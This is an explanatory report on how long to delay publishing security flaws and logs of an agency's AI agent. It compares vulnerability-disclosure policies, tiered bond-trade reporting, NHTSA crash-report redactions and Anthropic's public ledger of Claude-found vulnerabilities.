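Anthropic announced a similar change three days after Project Zero. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for others. The new windows apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and makers whose serious flaws are already past the old deadline get another 30 days. Anthropic also cites rediscovery as a reason, and adds that models can now help write the fixes, so both parts of k have risen.

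Neither announcement gives a figure for how often other people rediscover a reported flaw. Outsiders can see why the windows should shrink, but without that figure they can't tell whether 30 days is better than 20 or 45.

The two policies differ on when to publish after a fix. Anthropic generally waits to publish the full technical details so that users can install the update, although it is cutting this wait from 45 days to 30. Under the rules planned for 2028, if a maker fixes a serious flaw on day 25, Project Zero will publish everything on day 30, while Anthropic would normally publish the full details around day 55.

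Anthropic's wait makes sense if many attackers still depend on a written explanation. But it also gives defenders less time to study each fix. When Project Zero introduced its own 30-day wait in 2021, Willis conceded that defenders would find it harder to decide which updates were urgent, test whether a fix worked and write software to detect attacks.

Anthropic has also kept more exceptions. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* can give a maker 14 more days if it is making progress. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target falls to 7 days, with a possible 7 more. Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for flaws that are slow to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure or a technical standard. These exceptions are reasonable, but each one requires the kind of negotiation that Project Zero says it can no longer manage.

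### Whether severity should set the clock

Anthropic gives makers less time for more severe flaws. Project Zero gives every flaw the same time, because severity affects the damage an attacker can do but not the chance that an attacker will find the flaw.

The model partly supports Project Zero. If severity raised only A, the harm from early exposure, the best delay would be longer for a severe flaw, which is the opposite of Anthropic's rule. But severity also raises b, the harm from silence, because users who could have protected themselves remain exposed to worse attacks. If A and b rise in the same proportion, their ratio stays the same and so does the best delay.

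The better argument for Anthropic's rule is that maintainers have limited time. A maintainer who receives ten reports on Monday can't fix them all by Friday, and staggered deadlines put the dangerous flaws first. They should also reduce the risk that a maintainer puts off a serious flaw with no deadline to fix a trivial one that has a deadline. Project Zero has less need for staggered deadlines because it reports only flaws that substantially affect security.

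Severity ratings are easier to manipulate than dates, however. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a rating, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view. A maintainer who wants 15 more days therefore has a reason to rate a high-severity flaw as medium. Active attacks override the rating, but by then the extra time may already have caused harm.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states that the company does "not commit to strict publication timelines". OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only after the software maker agrees. It can publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the maker can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, the law requires publication, or OpenAI considers publication essential to protecting itself or others.

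This is an event rule with several possible events, and OpenAI decides whether most of them have occurred. The rule can allow enough time for a difficult repair and avoids imposing an arbitrary deadline on small projects. But a maker can delay publication by withholding consent while appearing busy, and OpenAI can allow the delay. As with Anthropic's withheld transcripts, outsiders have no date after which they can call a report overdue. Project Zero's researchers had disappointing results when they let makers control the timing, though OpenAI's right to publish without consent gives it some leverage that a purely voluntary system lacks.

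### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publishing a software flaw makes the vendor release a fix sooner. They found that publication made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. The flaws they studied date from the early 2000s, long before language models could find flaws or write fixes.

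The result is less certain than it looks. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyses the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003. Its first plot shows that published flaws stayed unfixed longer than privately reported ones. The post suggests that people tend to report the worst flaws privately and that makers fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of maker, it concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to fix, or 63% longer in a revised version.

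That conclusion seems to rest on a backwards reading of the statistics. The post models the chance that a fix arrives at each moment, so a positive effect means a shorter wait. Its average effect for private reporting is positive, which would mean that private reports got faster fixes. Severity also has a positive effect, as expected if makers fix the worst flaws first. The post calls its model's quality very poor, so it isn't strong evidence against Arora and colleagues' finding, but it doesn't confirm that finding either.

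Project Zero's experience is more relevant to deadlines, because the makers were responding to the threat of publication. One maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. There was no comparison group, and makers may have improved partly by neglecting other people's reports. Still, fixes had often taken more than six months, and later almost all of them met a 90-day deadline. A change that large is probably due in part to the deadline. The 2020 trial suggests that this effect is limited, because makers responded to the deadline but not to the offer of more installation time for an early fix.

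### Tiered delays for bond trades

European financial rules offer a model for matching the delay to the sensitivity of the information. When an investor sells a very large holding of bonds, a dealer often buys all of it and resells it over several days or weeks. EBF's *Joint Association Statement MiFIR RTS 2 post trade transparency for bonds* (2024), an industry submission, argues that if details of the trade come out too soon, prices move against the dealer, which would make dealers less willing to take on such trades.

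Trading venues and investment firms must normally publish a bond trade within five minutes, but may delay the details of larger ones. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1246* (2025) sets the limits that have applied since 2 March 2026. For a company bond with a good credit rating, issued in euros, pounds or dollars, they are:

| Size of trade, if at least €500 million of the bond is outstanding | Size of trade, if less is outstanding | Latest publication of the price | Latest publication of the volume |
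|---|---|---|---|
| €1.5 million or more | – | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| – | €500,000 or more | End of the day | End of the day |
| €7.5 million or more | – | End of the next trading day | 1 week |
| – | €2 million or more | End of the second trading day | 2 weeks |
| €15 million or more | €5 million or more | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

The rules treat bonds with a smaller amount outstanding as harder to sell, so smaller trades in them qualify for a long delay. A regulator can check both the trade's size and the amount outstanding, which leaves a dealer little room to argue that a trade is sensitive. A dealer could still combine two trades to cross a threshold, but would then have to take on the risk of the larger trade.

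In the middle tiers, the price comes out days before the volume. Other investors mainly need the price, while the volume shows how much the dealer may still have to sell. Each delayed trade has a code for its tier, so readers can see which rule the firm used.

The tiers are still compromises. ICMA (2025), a bond-market association, objected that the proposed delays for some rarely traded bonds differed substantially from the time dealers would need to sell them. Government bonds can get further concessions. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, announced that from 4 May firms could omit the volume of some medium-sized government bond trades until the end of the day. An agency that adopts tiers should expect requests for similar concessions from its own departments.

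### Tiers for the agency's agent

The agency can keep 30 days as its standard delay and use other rules where the danger is clearly shorter or longer. As with bond prices and volumes, different fields of one entry can have different release dates:

| Information | Release | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to public web pages that anyone can already see | The next day | Day 1 |
| Everything without a special rule | Day 30 | Day 30 |
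| The server and setting in a repair covering several servers | Day 30, or the day after the last server gets the fix if that is later | Day 60 |
| Actions taken during an investigation of a suspected intruder | Day 30, or the day after the agency closes the case if that is later | Day 180 |

Passwords and personal data have no tier because the agency removes them before release.

The 3 March entry would still appear on 2 April. It would show that the agent changed a server setting, which ticket the change was made under and who permitted it, but not yet which server or setting. The fourteenth server gets the fix on 11 April, so the agency would release the remaining fields on 12 April. If the job ran late, they would come out on 2 May anyway. The job should take 39 days, which leaves three weeks for an absent technician or a late update from a supplier.

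The agency can automatically take the job's end date from the servers' configuration histories, which show when the last server changed, and shouldn't rely on someone closing the ticket. The 60 days should also run from each action, not from the latest work on the ticket, because otherwise adding a fifteenth server would delay publication of all the earlier entries.

Software should assign the tier based on the tool and ticket type before the agency publishes the entry's hash on 4 March. The agency can then publish the tier and the latest release date with the hash, so that nobody can move the entry to a slower tier after it becomes embarrassing. A manager could still open a false repair job to get the longer limit, but the job would have to involve other servers to be believable.

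If a server can't get the fix by day 60, the agency can first take it offline or block the old protocol another way. If neither is possible, it could allow a single 14-day extension, provided it publishes the reason and someone outside the maintenance team approves. For the entry of 3 March, that would move the final date to 16 May.

These limits are starting points, and the agency should compare them with how long its repairs take. If nearly all repairs finish within 25 days, a 60-day limit mostly protects the slow ones. Project Zero planned to shorten its deadlines after 2021 but set no binding dates, and it did not shorten them for five years. Its new policy sets a date for each reduction. The agency could do the same, for example by announcing now that the 60-day limit will fall to 45 days next January.

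## How entries are reviewed and redacted for security

Software can assign an entry's release dates on 4 March, but it can't reliably tell whether the entry contains a password, or whether the fields due for release reveal what is in the fields the agency wants to withhold. Security reviewers have to check for both before day 30.

### From scan to release

On 4 March, after the agency publishes the day's hashes, a scanner searches entry 121 for credentials and personal data and finds neither. A separate rule compares each entry with open repair tickets. It flags entry 121 because ticket 5127 covers fourteen servers, thirteen of which still accept the old protocol.

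The software then sorts the flagged entries by how soon somebody has to act. A working password goes to the front of the queue because the agency must replace it that day. Entry 121 can wait a couple of weeks. Unflagged entries go out automatically on their release date, but a person first reads a random sample of 200 a month. If 1% of the unflagged entries contained something dangerous, each month's sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

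On 20 March a reviewer opens entry 121 and can release it, redact part of it or extend the delay. The entry's tier already holds back the server's name and the setting until the repair job is finished, and the reviewer agrees. But the result field contains "confirmed OFF", which hints at what the agent changed. The agency commits to each field as a whole, so the reviewer has to hold back the entire result, including the harmless word "success".

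A second person from outside the maintenance team then checks the decision. This matters most when the reviewer has withheld something, because nobody outside the agency can tell that a redaction was unnecessary, whereas readers can see when too much was released.

On 2 April the agency publishes the entry with three redactions, each marked with a reason code and a latest release date. It publishes the redacted text on 12 April, once the last server has the fix.

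### What scanners miss

Most scanners detect sensitive data by its format. A provider's access keys may all begin with the same few letters, and a payment card number has a check digit, so a simple rule can find them. A password such as "bluebicycle" has no distinctive format, so these scanners can miss it. Oswal's software for shortening web addresses has the same weakness and misses a username in the middle of an address. Even removing every identifier may not be enough. If an agent contacts a specialist medical service, the service's name reveals something about the patient, and Oswal has no remedy for that.

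A scanner's accuracy depends on the text it reads, so the agency should measure that accuracy on its own log. It could plant 500 fake credentials in copies of old entries and count how many the scanner finds. That test covers only the kinds of secret the agency thought to plant, and it doesn't measure false alarms. People have to read a sample of genuine entries and compare their judgement with the scanner's to measure those.

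When secrets are rare, even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 40 of the month's 40,000 entries contain a working credential, and the scanner finds 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other entries. It catches 38 credentials, misses two and raises about 400 false alarms. Fewer than one in ten of its flags is real, and a reviewer who has dismissed thirty in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real. The agency could make the scanner more sensitive to catch the last two credentials, but reviewers would then have more false alarms to read.

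The tests can also stop working without anyone noticing. Oswal describes 49 automated checks that compared a generated table of disclosure rules with a hand-written one. When the developers deleted the hand-written table, the checks began comparing the generated table with itself, so they all passed. The replacement checks use expected values that a person wrote.

A change of settings can be just as hard to notice. If an administrator reclassifies the subject line of emails as safe to record, the log starts including that text without an error message or a refused action. Oswal's remedy is a cap, set by the organisation that runs the agent, which can only reduce what leaves that organisation's side, whatever the central settings allow. The cap is off by default.

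### Entries that give each other away

Entry 120, one minute before the change, is a routine status check in which the agent queried permit-01 for the protocols it accepted. The scanner doesn't flag this entry, so the agency would publish it automatically on 2 April, next to an entry in which it has redacted the server's name and the setting. Anyone who read the two entries together could work out both the name and the setting.

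Outsiders have already matched redacted American crash reports to known crashes. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance software to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports with some fields missing. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches nine of Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes in the news. Electrek is a trade outlet and openly critical of Tesla, but its method is easy to follow. The reports had no narrative, but they gave the city, month, vehicle, speed and time. Electrek converted the time to local time, compared it with the time police gave, and checked that no other crash that month fitted. After one of the crashes, in Clute, Texas, police had suggested that the driver had a medical episode. Tesla reported that driver assistance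 was on and the car was travelling at 104 mph.

In this case, the matching revealed something the public had good reason to know, but it could work just as well on permit applicants.

The reviewer needs to see entry 121 together with every entry that shares its ticket, server or time of night, and make one decision for all of them. Before release, somebody should try to work out the hidden values from everything that will be public by then, including earlier months of the log. Oswal notes that a recipient's email domain reveals little about that person, but a long series of domains shows whom an organisation deals with.

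### Release by default or hold by default

In a normal month, the software flags 3% of the agency's 40,000 entries, or 1,200, and people read only those. At ten minutes per entry, this takes 200 hours. Reading every entry would require about 42 full-time reviewers.

The agency must also decide what to do with a flagged entry that nobody has reviewed by day 30. It can release the entry unless someone has objected, or hold it until someone approves its release. The choice makes little difference as long as reviewers keep up with the flagged entries.

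Suppose a new scanning rule doubles the flags to 2,400 a month, while the reviewers can handle 1,500. Under the hold rule, the backlog grows by 900 entries a month. The reviewers clear about 50 entries a day, so if they take the oldest first, the wait grows like this:

| Time since the flags doubled | Entries waiting | Wait for a newly flagged entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 900 | 18 days |
| 2 months | 1,800 | 36 days |
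| 6 months | 5,400 | 108 days |
| 12 months | 10,800 | 216 days |

After about seven weeks, the wait for review exceeds 30 days. From then on, every newly flagged entry misses its release date, including the false alarms. These entries stay unpublished past that date even though nobody has decided to keep them secret, so a manager who wants the log to be less informative can make it so by not hiring a reviewer.

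Under the release rule, entries appear on time, but once the queue reaches 30 days, about 900 flagged entries a month are published unread. If one in twenty of these contains something dangerous, about 45 dangerous entries are published each month. An attacker could cause the overload by giving the agent hundreds of harmless tasks that trigger the scanner.

Reviewers may also hide the problem by working faster. If they spent six and a quarter minutes on each entry instead of ten, they could clear all 2,400, and no backlog would appear in the statistics. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend concentrating human attention on actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. Publishing a working password is such an action, unlike publishing a false alarm.

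The agency could instead publish an unreviewed entry on day 30 without the flagged field. Most of the entry would appear on time, and the possibly dangerous part would stay hidden. This works if the scanner has flagged the right field, which it wouldn't have done for entry 120. The agency would also need a deadline for reviewing hidden fields, or unreviewed fields would pile up in place of unreviewed entries.

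Grouping related entries helps more. If 1,200 of the 2,400 flags came from 100 repair jobs, and a reviewer could decide each job in half an hour, the month's work would fall from 400 hours to 250, which is what the reviewers can manage. They would also be more likely to treat related entries consistently.

### When the danger is an excuse

The review procedure depends on the agency wanting to publish whatever it safely can. But if its agent has broken the permit form for several hundred people, the agency may prefer that nobody reads the entry. It can then withhold the entry by calling it dangerous, and outsiders can't test that claim without the details. A reviewer who works alongside the team that made the mistake may also sincerely see a danger that an outsider would not.

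Statistics can expose some cases of redaction being used to hide mistakes. The agency could publish how often it withholds fields from entries for changes it later had to reverse, and how often it does so for similar changes that worked. If the rates were 30% and 3%, the agency should explain the difference. The reason might be innocent, since a failed repair can leave a server open to attack, but an outside reviewer could check a few of the entries.

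### Crash reports for automated driving

Companies file crash reports with NHTSA on the same form and under the same rules, so their reports can be compared. Information is withheld for commercial rather than security reasons, but here too the party that might be embarrassed decides what to mark as sensitive.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers cars with automated driving systems and cars with Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while the driver must keep paying attention. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash was serious enough. The company has five days to report if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a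 vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and many minor crashes go into monthly reports.

The company may claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Ticking a box hides either of the first two completely. In the narrative, the company must bracket the passages it wants to hide. It must also send NHTSA a letter with its reasons, and NHTSA may reject them.

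In practice, a company's confidentiality claim takes effect before anyone has judged it. NHTSA updates the public data every month and leaves out whatever companies have claimed as confidential, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NHTSA's own staff can read the full reports, but the regulator says federal law bars it from sharing the withheld parts with anyone else, so a state transport department sees the same version as the public.

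The amendment that took effect in June 2025 reduced reporting but kept the existing approach to confidentiality. It dropped a one-day deadline, exempted many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and generally allowed one company to report a crash that several would previously have had to report. Companies also no longer have to report a Level 2 car's crash if towing was the only serious consequence, as the consumer organisation Consumer Reports pointed out. NHTSA estimates that the companies' paperwork fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

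Tesla files about 85% of the driver-assistance reports. It has withheld the narrative from 99.9% of its own, by Electrek's count, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota have withheld it from almost none of theirs.

In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla says that disclosing its answers to follow-up questions about eight crashes would reveal what its software can do, which data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. In a court filing quoted by Electrek, Tesla argued that competitors could use the version numbers to judge how well each version works and to count its crashes.

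That commercial worry is plausible, but safety researchers would want the same count. It would be less useful to either group than Tesla suggests. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage in these reports, so a version with twice as many crashes may have been driven twice as far. The agency also says the reports aren't designed for comparing technologies.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld data. In March 2026 a federal judge allowed the regulator to keep Tesla's version numbers and narratives secret, but found that it had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information or Tesla's answers about whether its cars were within their design conditions, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The judge based confidentiality on how Tesla usually treats such information, so other carmakers' openness didn't count against it.

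NHTSA's history of "routinely" granting Tesla's requests also helped the company, which had come to rely on it. A regulator that approves nearly every claim can thus strengthen the next one. The agency should avoid creating a similar expectation in its own departments, for instance by stating that each approval covers one entry and expires.

In May 2026 Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported for its robotaxis. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that most were not the fault of the driving system. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two seem to have happened while a person was driving the car remotely. The redactions had therefore hidden both facts that favoured Tesla and facts that raised new questions. The release suggests that Tesla had claimed more confidentiality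 than it needed, although commercial information can also lose its value within a year.

Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that information about a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. The order already instructs companies to limit confidentiality claims to specific passages, but when a company brackets nearly everything, this instruction works only if NHTSA rejects the claim.

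### Safeguards and what they cost

The agency can make misuse harder, but every safeguard takes time from the people who review entries. Suppose reviewers withhold something in 400 of the 1,200 entries flagged in a normal month, and extend 100 of those past day 30. With some guesses about how long each task takes, the costs would be roughly:

| Safeguard | Work involved | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
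| Written grounds for withholding | 5 minutes for each of 400 entries | 33 |
| A published reason code for every redaction | A few seconds each | About 1 |
| A time limit on each extension | 10 minutes to reconsider each of 100 entries | 17 |
| A reviewer outside the operating team | 10 minutes for each of 400 entries | 67 |
| A route of appeal | 2 hours for each of 20 appeals | 40 |

Together they add about 158 hours to the 200 that the agency already spends on review.

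Written grounds should name the danger and the event that will end it, not just call the material "sensitive." For entry 121, the danger is that some servers are still waiting for the fix, and it ends when the repair job is finished. Publishing these grounds in March would reveal what the redaction is meant to hide, but the agency can release them with the missing fields on 12 April. Readers can then compare the stated danger with what the agent did, so a reviewer who invents a danger risks being found out a few weeks later.

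Reason codes are published immediately, so they can't be too specific. NHTSA's public reports use the same label for every confidential passage, so readers can count the redactions but learn little about them. The agency could use separate codes for credentials, personal data and unfinished work. Investigations should share the "unfinished work" code with repairs, because a separate code would warn the intruder.

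An extension should end automatically unless someone gives new grounds for renewing it. Otherwise the agency will forget some of its redactions, as American courts forgot their sealed surveillance orders. Overloaded reviewers may renew everything in bulk, so the outer limits of 60 and 180 days must still apply.

Outside review takes more time than any other safeguard and is probably the most useful, because the reviewer has no mistake of their own to hide. Only four of Shi and DiFranzo's 63 documents clearly describe a check independent of the system that acted, so such checks seem to be rare, or at least rarely documented. An outside reviewer is also one more person who could leak the entries or lose a password to an intruder. The agency could cut the time to 17 hours by having the reviewer read a random quarter of the withheld entries, provided the maintenance team can't predict which ones.

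NHTSA turned down requests for independent verification of crash reports, saying that checking would delay information it needs quickly and add to companies' work. That is reasonable for a regulator that wants early warnings and can investigate further itself. It would be a weaker reason for the agency handling the logs, which has 30 days to arrange a check before anything is due for release.

People who appeal can't argue about details they haven't seen, so an appeal should require only the entry number, and the agency should have to justify the redaction to someone who can read the whole entry. An appeal also has to be quicker than a lawsuit. The redactions in entry 121 last ten days after its first release, so even a two-week appeal would end after the missing details were published. Appeals are more useful for permanent redactions, and for investigations that can keep an entry hidden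 for up to 180 days.

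## What the public sees while entries are withheld

People can appeal against a redaction only if they know the entry exists. Until 2 April, the agency therefore has to acknowledge entry 121 on its public page without revealing what the agent did. One way to do this is staged disclosure, in which the operator first reveals that an entry exists, then some of its fields, and finally the whole entry. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws found by its Claude models is the fullest working example.

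### Anthropic's ledger, stage by stage

Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for security flaws, which it reports privately to each project's maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). Much of the early work used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first kept from the public because of its skill at attacking software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May and released with the ledger, explains that publishing full details before users had installed the fixes would put those users at risk. Until then, the company would give totals and a few examples.

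Each entry in the ledger passes through three stages:

| Stage | What the ledger shows | What it still hides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the maintainer knows | A SHA-3-512 hash and a commitment date | Everything else |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery | The project, the type of flaw and the details |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project, the type of flaw and usually Anthropic's analysis | Little or nothing |

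On 2 November 2026, the newest line had a hash beginning 7a7d464d009b, the date 1 November and the label "pre-disclosure". The line below it, dated 31 October, was at the next stage and showed that Claude and an outside security firm had both rated the flaw high-severity, but not which software contained it.

A severity rating is fairly safe to publish early, because an attacker who knows only that a flaw is rated "high" can't tell which of several hundred projects contains it. Publishing both the project and the type of flaw would narrow the search a great deal. But people who run the affected software can't act on a severity rating alone either, so the early stages are useless to them.

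### Checking a released finding

One released finding, ANT-2026-MVVACQKN, is a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. Its identifier in the ledger links to a page that Anthropic calls a finding card. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check such a finding against its hash:

1. Download the committed document from the card. It contains the project, the title, the flaw's location in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings at the time and a hash of the program that demonstrates the attack.
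2. Compute the file's SHA-3-512 hash. A free tool such as OpenSSL does this with one command and returns 128 characters.
3. Compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

The file has to match the original byte for byte. Anthropic sorts the field names and removes the spaces between them so that the same details always produce the same file. If a text editor adds a line break at the end, the hash changes and a genuine finding appears to fail verification.

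The comparison is most useful if the reader saved the ledger before Anthropic published the details. Anthropic publishes the card, the document and the hash, so a match among today's versions shows only that they agree with each other. The saved copy must also include the full hash, because the dashboard's front page displays only the first 12 characters. An ordinary computer could find two different documents whose hashes share those 12 characters in about 20 million attempts, which takes minutes, but nobody can find two whose hashes share all 128.

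Anthropic's list of committed fields doesn't include a salt. The description and reproduction steps are normally too long to guess word for word, but Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, so an entry with few details would be easier to guess.

### Withdrawals, duplicates and corrections

Anthropic's rule is never to remove a hash from the ledger. It marks an entry as withdrawn if it has retracted the finding, if the flaw was already known, or if an edit to the details produced a new hash and a new entry. It marks an entry as a duplicate if the flaw turns out to be the same as another of its own findings.

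After the details are public, a withdrawn finding normally keeps its card, which shows the date of withdrawal and any recorded reason. Anthropic also strikes through an advisory number published in error, and keeps a wrong patch date on the finding's timeline in an entry worded as a correction. If a security firm changes its severity rating, the card shows the new rating beside the one in the committed document.

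These rules work well for findings that are already public. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before publishing it, the public sees only a struck-through hash and a date. Anthropic could commit to two versions of a finding, publish the one it prefers and withdraw the other. Nothing suggests it has done this, and ordinary edits are a likelier explanation for many withdrawals, but the ledger would look the same in both cases.

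On 2 November, the ledger listed 419 entries as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Together they make up 28% of the ledger, though some were public before Anthropic marked them. Anthropic could safely publish many of those that weren't, because a false alarm doesn't help an attacker and a duplicate is safe to publish once the entry it duplicates is.

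### The counts of May and November

The dashboard also shows totals for each step between Claude's first suspicion and a repair. The May figures, except for the number of ledger entries, come from the original page, which Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
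| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Entries in the ledger | About 1,611 | 7,349 |

Anthropic says in its headline that it has "disclosed" 5,087 vulnerabilities. The word here means "reported to maintainers", as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. Security researchers often use it that way because telling the maker is the first step in disclosure, but it sounds as if the public could read about the vulnerabilities. "Reported privately" would be clearer on a public page.

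According to the November figures, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed about one in six. They confirmed 94.2% of those as real, including flaws other people had already reported and flaws the maintainers may never fix. Anthropic says it hasn't yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws it has reported, or 63%, directly to maintainers without an outside review, so the 94.2% figure does not cover them. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of all reports and patched 12%.

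Several definitions changed between May and November. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures cover all Claude models. In May, Anthropic said it sent unreviewed reports when maintainers asked for them. By November, it was also sending some in other cases. The ledger originally covered flaws Anthropic had reported, and now includes flaws it plans to report. The patched count is the best guide to progress, and Anthropic calls it more reliable than the number of confirmed flaws. But the count lags, and Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them.

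The totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements were also lower in November than in October. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many duplicates and some withdrawn findings, but didn't say how much each total fell. The November update seems to have still been the latest on 30 November, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) used its figures that day.

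### VulnCheck's complaints and what became of them

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared the ledger with other public records since its launch. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* listed a series of problems. Several concern CVE numbers, the catalogue numbers the security industry gives to publicly known flaws.

| Complaint in June | Position since |
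|---|---|
| The FreeBSD flaw, the only one with a CVE number in Anthropic's first announcement, is missing | Listed by November |
| Only 14 of 27 published findings show a CVE number, though all have one | Partly answered: Garrity's example, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost, now has its number |
| The dashboard counts 88 advisories, but the ledger shows only 27 fixed flaws | Still mismatched in November: 629 patched, 217 marked fixed |
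| Ten findings are past the 90-day deadline, and 168 more will reach it within a month | Anthropic admitted in November that serious findings were overdue |
| The ledger has had no real update in nearly three weeks | Anthropic made updates dated 26 August, 2 October and 2 November |
| Severity ratings appear without the scores behind them | Still missing in September |

In June, Garrity found the Ghost flaw under the identifier ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, but the November dashboard lists its CVE number under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Anthropic's rules on duplicates and edits could explain the change, but a reader has to find the old entry to learn which rule applied.

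The gap between patched and fixed entries is harder to explain. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws by early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), but almost eight weeks later the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic normally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so an entry might not appear as fixed until then. That wait can't account for the difference unless Anthropic later withdrew or merged many of the findings.

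The overdue findings are the most serious problem, because the deadline stops temporary secrecy from becoming permanent. On 16 November, Anthropic said that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication. It gave the maintainers 30 more days and promised to publish the reports on the dashboard after that. It didn't say how many flaws were overdue or how old the oldest was. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Garrity had found the first ten overdue entries five months earlier.

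VulnCheck's later article, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is less careful. It says Anthropic had fixed "just 15 more" flaws since September. That is the rise in ledger entries marked fixed, from 202 to 217, but the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208. The article also treats a jump in duplicates as a sign that others were finding the flaws first. Under Anthropic's definitions, however, a duplicate matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and the jump came with the November clean-up.

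VulnCheck attributes 442 flaws with CVE numbers to Anthropic, while the dashboard counts 230. The two counts differ in scope, since VulnCheck includes every flaw it can trace to Anthropic, even those the ledger doesn't cover. Still, an outsider can assemble a fuller list from public advisories than the operator's page provides.

### What an outsider can verify

An outsider who saved an earlier copy of the ledger can confirm that a released finding matches its earlier hash and that no hash has disappeared. The maintainer's advisory and the repaired code are separate evidence that the flaw was real. Anthropic also publishes a checksum, a hash of the data behind each update, so readers can detect a mismatch between the page's figures and its machine-readable record. The checksum can't show that the figures are accurate, because Anthropic computes it from its own data.

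The commitment dates are much weaker evidence. Anthropic warns that the dates come from its own records and may be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when someone outside the company first saved or recorded the hash.

Suppose another researcher announces a flaw on 20 October. Anthropic could write its own report on 25 October, date the commitment 12 October and list the hash on 2 November. The ledger therefore couldn't settle a dispute over who found the flaw first, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this. Having witnesses sign each update would at least establish when a hash became public.

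Outsiders also can't easily tell when an entry is overdue. The deadline runs from the day Anthropic sends its report, but until the window closes, the ledger gives only the dates of commitment and discovery. Someone who saves every update can see that an entry moved from "pre-disclosure" to "disclosed" between, say, 2 October and 2 November. They would then know when a 90-day deadline falls only to within a month, and that uncertainty would matter more with a 30-day deadline.

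Outsiders cannot tell which findings are missing from the ledger. About 30,600 of the 37,966 candidates have no entry. Many are probably false alarms or flaws waiting for review, but if Anthropic decided never to report a real flaw, the ledger would contain no trace of it.

In April, before the ledger existed, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) criticized Anthropic for showing only its successes. Readers could not tell how often the model had reported flaws in sound code. The dashboard now shows that outside firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but it has no such figure for unreviewed reports. Early results from one project are discouraging. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a separate Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. They confirmed six as low-severity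 flaws and had yet to assess nine.

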